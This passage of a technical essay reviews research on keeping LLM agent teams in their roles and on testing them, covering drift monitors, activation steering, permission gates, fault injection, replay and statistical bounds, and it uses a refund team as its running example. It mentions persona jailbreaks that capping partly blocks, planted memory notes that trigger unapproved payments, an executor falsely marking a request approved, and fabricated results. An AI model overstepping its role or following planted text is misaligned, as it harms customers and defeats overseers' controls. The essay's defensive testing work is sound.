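| Ten agents, one model | 68.1, 74.6 | 61.9, 68.7 | 36.9, 42.3 |
| Ten agents, five model families | 67.5, 75.8 | 62.1, 70.2 | 36.8, 43.6 |
| Twelve agents, at least five families | 66.8, 76.4 | 61.5, 71.1 | 36.4, 44.2 |

With ATC, the twelve-agent team's role consistency on EntCollabBench (the share of turns that a judge considered in role) rose from 78.2 to 93.5 percent, and average drift energy fell from 0.29 to 0.11. When the researchers provoked confusion by asking an agent to do another agent's job, task success was 70.8 percent with ATC and 57.9 percent with the fixed workflow.

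The fall in drift energy is weak evidence, because ATC rewrites messages to reduce parts of that quantity. Role consistency is a more independent measure, but it depends on an automated judge, and Maliha and colleagues do not report checking that judge against human reviewers. The judge might also give higher scores to messages that only sound more like the role.

Task success is the best evidence of the three, because a message can't raise it just by sounding right. But ATC redrafts every message, which might help even without any attention to roles, and none of the tests compared it with a model that simply revised each message. None of the alternatives enforced permissions for each agent either, so the results can't show what ATC adds to such permissions. In one published example, an executor tries to mark a request as approved in shared memory, which a gate could have blocked.

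The reported number of model calls is also puzzling. Rewriting every message should nearly double it, but the average rose only from 12.4 per run with role prompts alone to 15.2 with ATC. If 12.4 is right, each of the twelve agents spoke about once per run, so the benchmark provides little evidence about long conversations.

Even at face value, 93.5 percent per turn leaves many breaches in a run. If turns are independent, the chance that all 100 turns of a run stay in role is

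0.935¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

so about 999 runs in 1,000 would contain a breach. For a run of 17 turns, the length of the refund team's clean run, the chance of no breach is 32 percent with ATC and 1.5 percent with the fixed workflow. This is a large improvement, and it would make a person's review of the remaining breaches much quicker. It would not be acceptable for payments. Clustered breaches would leave more runs clean.

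A version of ATC that uses less compute rewrites only messages whose energy exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it rewrote about a quarter of messages, and the twelve-agent team reached 85.1 percent role consistency and 71.3 percent task success.

### Changing the model's activations

For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Operators who run an open-weight model can change these numbers before the next layer uses them, but customers of hosted models can't.

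Pramanik and colleagues do this with a system called ATLAS. It feeds descriptions of the task, the agent's role and the current shared state through the model and records which directions the activations take. For each token, ATLAS then replaces the activations h at one middle layer with

h + αKh

where the matrix K picks out those directions and α is 0.15. If the task, role and state have equal weight, ATLAS strengthens a direction that belongs only to the role by 5 percent, and one that all three share by up to 15 percent. After each turn it fades the old state directions and adds a new one if the conversation has moved on. The method can only amplify what is already there. If the activations contain nothing in the role's directions, multiplying it changes nothing.

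The idea comes from a pilot study of 14,832 turns in 200 conversations among ten agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted on whether each turn had drifted from its task or role or relied on outdated information. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity to the role's directions averaged 0.80 on turns without drift and 0.41 on turns with drift. Similarity to the task and the state fell by about as much. In 87 percent of failures, the average similarity had dropped below 0.55 within the previous two turns.

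This shows that drift comes with a change in the activations, which could be a useful warning sign. But the study doesn't report how many drops were false alarms, with no failure following. It also doesn't show that the change in activations causes the drift, since an agent that starts doing something else will have different activations anyway.

In the main tests, a twelve-agent team using ATLAS had a role consistency of 93.5 percent (ATC's identical figure comes from a different benchmark). The strongest alternative, another activation method, reached 83.8 percent. Two human reviewers checked 200 turns, and their consensus differed from the judge that scored role consistency on 11.5 percent of them. That is more than the 6.5 percent of the ATLAS team's turns that the judge marked as out of role. The advantage over the alternatives is probably real, but the exact figure is not reliable.

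Steering also accounts for less than half of ATLAS's lead on a test of long-term memory. ATLAS scored 54.1 and the best alternative 49.3. Without steering, ATLAS scored 52.1, so steering added 2.0 of the 4.8 points. Removing only the role directions lowered the score to 49.1, which is worse than no steering at all. Part of that drop therefore comes from steering with an incomplete set of directions, so the whole drop can't be taken as a measure of how much the role directions matter.

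ATC and ATLAS are not independent evidence. Maliha, Pramanik and Sumit Kumar Jha wrote both papers, the second with Susmit Jha. Both sets of experiments use mostly the same agent roles, cap runs at 200 turns and produce a summary every 20 turns. A weakness in the group's test software or its way of judging roles could therefore affect both results, and only a replication by another group could rule that out.

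A different group tested a gentler kind of intervention in *The Assistant Axis*. The researchers had models play 275 characters and compared the activations with those of the models' ordinary helpful manner. The difference gives a direction v, the Assistant Axis. Activation capping, their method, acts only when the activations fall too low along v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v, and τ is the lowest value the method accepts. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 5 and h extends 2 units along v, the method adds 3 units in that direction. If h already extends 6 units, the method leaves it unchanged.

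The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses and applied the cap in several later layers. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the cap cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious character by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without the cap, these prompts had worked at least 65 percent of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed with it.

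Capping holds a model to its general assistant character but doesn't account for its role in a team. It might stop the checker from writing as if it were the customer. It probably wouldn't stop the checker from planning, because a planner is just as assistant-like as a checker. It could do harm in a simulation where an agent is supposed to play an angry customer. A developer could look for a direction that separates checkers from planners, but the researchers didn't test one.

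### When an agent is right to leave its role

Suppose a payer agent is about to send $310 for order 2 when it sees that the shop has already mailed a replacement. Judging claims is the checker's job, but the payer has found a real mistake. A strict message filter might replace the payer's warning with "Ready to pay order 2".

Maliha and colleagues audited 100 turns in which roles legitimately overlapped. They found harmful rewriting in 5.6 percent of cases at the normal setting and 18.4 percent when λ was 2. Percentages of 100 turns would be whole numbers, so these figures are presumably averages. Pramanik and colleagues found that their judges disagreed most about agents that did something useful outside their authority, so strict filters are most likely to make mistakes in cases where the agent's help may be most valuable.

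Keeping agents in role can also reduce a team's score. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, a module meant to split up problems learned during training to solve them itself. Keeping it in its role removed 86 percent of the apparent gain from that training. The paper proposes a remedy called Role Anchor, which measures how much the role prompt changes a module's predictions and penalises training that alters this effect. In a pipeline that looks up documents before answering, training with Role Anchor reached the same accuracy, and the answers still depended on the documents.

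*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) goes further and calls fixed roles a mistake, because a language model can switch freely from one job to another. That is a good argument against roles that exist only to divide up skills, but it doesn't apply to the refund team's main division. The shop separates approval from payment so that one confused or deceived agent can't do both, however skilled it is. The paper's experiments also support some limits, since agents with almost complete freedom scored 0.503 for quality and agents that worked in a set sequence scored 0.724. To test roles based on skill, a developer can compare a team with enforced roles against a single agent on the same tasks, as *TeamBench* (2026) does.

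The shop can avoid most of the conflict by restricting agents' actions more tightly than their messages. Every agent should be able to report a problem in a typed message that no filter rewrites, but only the agent with the right role should be able to act on it.

### Changing roles with permission

Sometimes the agent with the right role is unavailable or is the problem, and another has to take over. Some systems already support temporary permissions. *AC4A* (2026) records current permissions, lets a user add or remove them during a run, and arranges resources in a hierarchy so that a permission can cover just one part of it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a catalogue of roles and loads the one it needs. The software blocks tools from roles the agent hasn't loaded, but the agent can load a second role if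 the conversation moves on, such as when a support customer turns from a technical question to a bill. In the refund team, the checker's catalogue would have to leave out the payer role, because otherwise the checker could load it.

The shop could handle role changes like this:

1. An agent reports the problem, with the order number, the evidence and the action it thinks is needed. The orchestrator puts that order on hold and lets the others continue.
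2. The orchestrator passes the report to the agent whose role covers it. Most cases should end here, with no change of role.
3. If that agent can't act, ordinary code looks up the requested change in a fixed table. The table rules out dangerous combinations, including those with actions the agent has already taken in the run. Anything not in the table goes to a person, and no agent decides on its own request.
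4. The gate grants permission for one action on one order, with a maximum amount and an expiry after a few steps. All the usual checks still apply.
5. The orchestrator updates the role descriptions in the prompts and the monitor's list of allowed actions, so that the monitor doesn't count the authorised action as drift.
6. The gate withdraws the permission after the action or at the expiry, and logs who asked, which rule allowed it and what happened.

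Suppose both payers stop responding while an approved refund of $150 is waiting. The checker asks to make the payment, but the rules in the table don't allow it because the checker approved that order. The planner has approved nothing, so it may make one payment of up to $150 for that order within five steps. If a payer might already have sent the money, the order would stay on hold until it was clear whether the payment had been made.

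The shop should also cap role changes per run, as it caps reopened work. It should count wrong refusals as well as breaches, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends for any system of limited permissions. Many wrong refusals would mean the table is too strict. A customer's message can mislead an agent into filing a false report, so when the shop loosens the table, it should add only entries that would do no serious harm if the report behind the request were false.

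## Testing whether the properties hold

Loosening that table changes the system, so the shop's earlier test results no longer describe it. A new prompt, tool or model has the same effect. The shop therefore needs a test that it can repeat after every change:

1. Record every step of every run in a fixed format.
2. Check the contracts after each step, not just at the end.
3. Run many requests, and run each one several times.
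4. Disturb the system with slow services, lost messages and misleading text, and run it again.
5. In each failed run, find the first step that broke a contract.
6. Replay the run, fix the cause and keep the recording as a test.
7. Repeat all of this after any change to the agents, tools, rules or code.

Paduraru and colleagues describe such a procedure in the framework that also contains the progress measure and the role drift score. Their March 2026 paper reports no experiments. A follow-up, *Trace-to-Logic Assurance for Agentic AI* (Paduraru, Macovei and Stefanescu, 2026), is about mining probabilistic rules from recorded traces. The experiments below on faults, replay and repeated runs come from other groups.

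### Recording and checking each step

The framework stores one typed record per step. For the payment at step 6 of the clean run, it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent and role | Payer A, payer |
| State before the step | $0 refunded, order 1 approved |
| Action | Pay $420 for order 1 |
| Result | Transaction number |
| Evidence | The approval at step 4 |
| Contracts checked | Caller is a payer; approval matches; total at most $1,000 |
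| Verdict | All kept |

If a contract fails, the verdict lists the contract, its severity and the system's response, such as a retry or a block. A step contract applies to a single record, and a trace contract applies to everything recorded so far.

Checking every prefix (the trace up to a given step) matters because a later step can hide a violation. Suppose a payer pays for order 2 at step 9 and the checker approves it at step 10. A check of every prefix fails at step 9, but a check of only the final state passes because order 2 is by then both approved and paid.

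The cause of a violation may come before the first violating step. In the run that refunded $1,100, the second payment broke the limit because the payer had read an outdated total. The evidence links let a developer trace the payment back to that reading.

### Searching for the cheapest disturbance

Ordinary test runs may never include the circumstances that cause a violation. Paduraru and colleagues therefore search for the smallest disturbance δ that breaks a contract:

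minimise cost(δ), subject to the run breaking at least one trace contract

A disturbance might reword a request, delay a tool, shuffle search results or plant a note in shared memory. Its score is a weighted sum of the tokens changed, the faults switched on and the size of any changes to tool results. Suppose a changed token adds 1 and a timeout adds 20. If an eight-token sentence in a complaint and a timeout each lead to an unapproved payment, the search returns the sentence because it scores 8 rather than 20. The search can try disturbances at random, evolve them from earlier attempts or train a model to choose them.

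Randomness can mislead this search. If a system breaks a contract in 1 percent of ordinary runs, a search that tries 300 harmless disturbances once each has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that appears to cause a break. The shop should rerun each candidate many times, with and without the disturbance. For trained attackers, Paduraru and colleagues subtract points when a disturbance gives different results on replay. This discourages attackers from relying on chance breaks, but it also steers the search away from real faults that appear in one run out of ten.

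### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection simulates ordinary breakdowns at the system's boundaries, such as a service that times out or a message that arrives incomplete. In the framework, a fault is contained if the system detects it within w steps, responds within another w′ steps and still satisfies its contracts at the end. The containment rate is the fraction of injected faults that are contained.

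For example, suppose the payment service's reply at step 6 is lost, with w = 2 and w′ = 3. The orchestrator has until step 8 to mark the payment as unknown. If it does so at step 8, it has until step 11 to query the service about the payment. If it pays again instead, it has detected the fault but not contained it.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. They checked whether each planned fault had happened, because a run can end before the fault is due. Of the 15,882 faults that did happen, 80.2 percent ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of an error, and the figure was 76.2 percent when the fault had removed part of a message. A containment rate that counts only visible errors would miss these failures.

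The team's structure mattered more than its model. In matched cases, switching to a flat workflow fixed 19.3 to 27.0 percent of the failures, while switching the model fixed 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Agents in the flat workflow often had another way to get the missing evidence.

A failure after an injected fault shows little if the system also fails the task without the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) injects a fault only after the same agent has solved the task without one, and separately reports the runs it can't classify.

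The test also needs its own record of what happened, separate from the orchestrator's log. A log damaged by the fault can't reliably show whether a customer was paid twice, so the shop should check the payment service's records. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, kept a separate record while crashing and restarting an agent system that updated alerts, tickets and case files. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler designs repeated the action 117 times, and the full design never did. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target system for the action's result, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 crashes that came just after an action left its outcome unknown. Xu reused 96 recorded model replies throughout. A team that does the same can run thousands of such trials without paying for more model calls.

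Delays are harder to interpret. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of programming agents. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, since two undisturbed runs of the same task can also differ by a minute. Comparing two sets of undisturbed runs would show how much of it is.

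### How many clean runs are enough

If each run has a chance p of a violation and the runs are independent, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Runs, all clean | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

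A shop with 1,000 requests a day could pass a test of 300 clean runs and still have up to ten bad runs a day. If one of the test runs breaks a contract, bounding the failure rate at 1 percent takes 473 runs instead of 299. If the shop then fixes the fault, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs came from a different system.

Running 30 requests ten times each also gives 300 runs. But if violations depend mostly on the request, the test has effectively sampled only 30 cases, and the bound is closer to 9.5 percent than to 1 percent.

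This effect can be strong in coding agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software faults. One agent, using DeepSWE-preview, succeeded in 34.4 percent of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, five independent attempts would all have succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time (0.344⁵). The actual figure was 15.5 percent, so the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The shop should therefore add new requests before repeats when estimating an overall violation rate. Repeats are useful for finding requests that sometimes go wrong.

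### Telling two versions apart

Suppose the old refund team kept its contracts in 97 of 100 runs and the new one in 99 of 100. If the two versions were equally reliable, the four runs that broke a contract would fall at random among the 200, and a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen 62 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 91.5 to 99.4 percent for the old team and 94.6 to nearly 100 percent for the new one. Detecting a true difference between 97 and 99 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 770 runs of each version.

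Single benchmark scores have the same problem. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated an evaluation with nothing changed, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to zero didn't help.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. If the shop requires 95 percent compliance, 97 clean runs out of 100 is inconclusive because the confidence interval extends below 95 percent. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is right if the shop already knows the old rate was 90 percent, but if it has to measure both versions, it needs about 215 runs of each. Even at 100 runs per scenario, a suite of 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run costs $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping a test as soon as the evidence was strong enough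 reduced the number of runs by 78 percent.

### Checking live data again and again

Stopping early is safe only with a test designed for it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that an ordinary guarantee covers one look at the data, fixed in advance. Suppose the shop accepts a violation rate of 1 percent and checks each day's runs with an ordinary test that has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. After 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent. If the shop instead retests all the data so far each day, the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

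A sequential test stays valid however often the shop looks. One version keeps a running score M, which starts at 1. To detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent, the monitor multiplies M by 0.97/0.99 after each clean run and by 0.03/0.01 = 3 after each violation. If the true rate is 1 percent, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.97/0.99) + 0.01 × 3 = 1

so M has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M ever reaches 1/α to at most α. If the alarm sounds at M = 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5 percent. Three violations in the first 17 runs set it off, and so do four in the first 72. If the rate really is 3 percent, the alarm takes between about 230 and 310 runs on average.

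M is an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines as a quantity whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true, whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a single run of a language-model agent. After each step, a verifier scores the agent's work. The software estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio gets too high. On one of six datasets, this kept up to 90 percent of the agent's accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the threshold has to be set from recorded successful runs. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the method needs at least 299 such runs (log 0.05/log 0.99, rounded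 up), the same number as for a clean test.

A score accumulated since launch reacts slowly to later changes. After 1,000 runs at the accepted 1 percent, M is typically about 0.0001, and a rise to 3 percent would then take more than 900 runs to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as change-point detection, which balances false alarms against delay. The shop could reset M to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It would then detect a change much sooner, but the alarm would eventually sound even if nothing had changed.

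### Reporting three results separately

Suppose the shop tests three versions of its team, with 300 runs each:

| Version | Finished | Safe abort | Stopped by a limit | Broke a contract | Correct refunds, no contract broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 276 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 270 |
| C | 297 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 285 |

Version A aborts every run at step 1, so it scores perfectly on termination and contract compliance but helps no customers. Version C helped the most customers but broke its contracts in nine runs, and those breaches may include payments that the shop can't recover. Averaging termination, compliance and success into one score could hide either problem.

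Runs stopped by a limit also need their own column. Paduraru and colleagues count a safe abort as termination, so a looping run that the orchestrator shuts down cleanly at step 40 may count as a success. Version B would then score 100 percent for termination, although 18 of its runs were stuck or too slow.

The shop should also report blocked actions, because a single bug in the gate would let them through. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends listing attempted and blocked actions, keeping the measures separate, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Setting the minimums in advance prevents the shop from choosing a standard that its system happens to meet.

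In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) extracted rules from agents' prompts, checked 424 customer-service traces against them, and found violations that scoring the outcome had missed.

When an agent attempts each task several times, its success rate can be measured in two ways. Paduraru and colleagues include Success@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts. A customer requesting a refund gets only one run, and its payments are final, so the shop needs the share of requests that succeed on every attempt, usually written pass^k. With five attempts per task, the DeepSWE-preview agent solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time.

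### What replay can reproduce

A full replay answers every model and tool call with its recorded reply. No model runs, so the provider's randomness has no effect. The code between the calls behaves as it did before, as long as the recording includes everything that code depends on. For a multi-agent run, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) records the model and tool exchanges, their order and dependencies, the task and the configuration.

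Paduraru and colleagues record the random seed, tool outputs, retrieved documents and injected faults so that they can replay a run. With a hosted model, the shop should also record the model's replies, because a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same reply, according to Microsoft's documentation.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays a recorded run up to a chosen point and executes new code from there. This can test a new gate, whereas a full replay can't if it also returns the payment's old result. One of the paper's six test incidents is a refund whose amount matched the order number. The test sends the recorded refund request to the new payment tool, with no real money involved, and passes only if the tool refuses it. In all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code.

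Each recording tests only one input. Suppose the recorded refund was for $48,213 and the fix is a cap of $500. If a programmer later changes the cap to $5,000 by mistake, the test still passes because $48,213 exceeds both caps. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and no test based on the recordings could detect 110 of them. Their incidents each had only three steps and used simulated models, with no loops or teams of agents.

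The recording can't be used past the point where new code changes what happens. If the gate now refuses the checker's payment, the recorded message reporting that payment is false, so the agents have to continue live. A new prompt or model needs repeated live runs from the point where it first takes effect. The shop can restart the team 100 times from just before the violation and count how often it recurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly reports how often a repeated model call leads to the same action, rather than assuming it always does.

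### Long runs that the tests miss

Suppose one request in 2,000 contains 30 or more orders, and such requests always break a contract. A random test of 300 requests has an 86 percent chance of including none of them. The bound of 1 percent would be correct, since the true rate is 0.05 percent. But a shop with 10,000 requests a day would have five violations a day, all from its largest customers.

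The shop should therefore test long requests as a separate group with its own count of runs. It can also save the state of runs that reach a late step, for example step 30, and continue each one several times. If 2 percent of runs get that far and 10 percent of the continuations break a contract, late violations affect about 0.2 percent of all runs. This method takes far fewer steps than thousands of complete runs, but continuations of the same saved run are not independent, so the shop needs saved states from many different runs. The tests must also use the same step limit as the live system, because a lower limit would cut off the long runs.

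Injected faults may not resemble natural ones either. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on healthy runs and tested them on natural failures. The monitors caught one of three fabricated results, and without recalibration they ranked the runs no better than chance. A simple check that the work was complete caught all seven runs that had stopped early without an error. The samples are tiny, but the results are a reason to add every real incident to the test suite.

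### Checking ordinary code exhaustively

The shop can check some parts of the system exhaustively instead of relying on samples. *A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani et al., 2025) describes an agent as a finite control program plus a language model that randomly selects among the actions the program permits. A model checker, which explores every state a program can reach, can test the control program by allowing the language model to choose any permitted action at every step. A property that passes this test holds for any language model. Bhardwaj notes that the method can't cover the language model itself, because natural language gives it a practically infinite number of states.

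The two payers show the advantage over testing. Each reads the total and then pays, so there are four events and six possible orders:

| Order of events | Within $1,000? |
|---|---|
| A reads, A pays, B reads, B pays | Yes |
| B reads, B pays, A reads, A pays | Yes |
| The four orders in which both read before either pays | No |

A model checker examines all six orders and reports the four bad ones. Live tests could miss the fault in 3,000 runs, because the payers might almost never read at the same moment. With the shared gate, the model checker finds no bad order.

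The shop should check the gate, the step counter, the timeouts, the order of locks, the message protocol and the table of role changes this way, or prove them correct, because they are small and have exact rules. A search for unlimited loops covers the code around them. The shop still needs repeated runs to find out whether the checker approves the right claims.

A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the outside world. If the shop's proof depends on the payment service ignoring repeated requests with the same identifier, the shop should test this by sending the same request twice to the service's test system and counting the payments.
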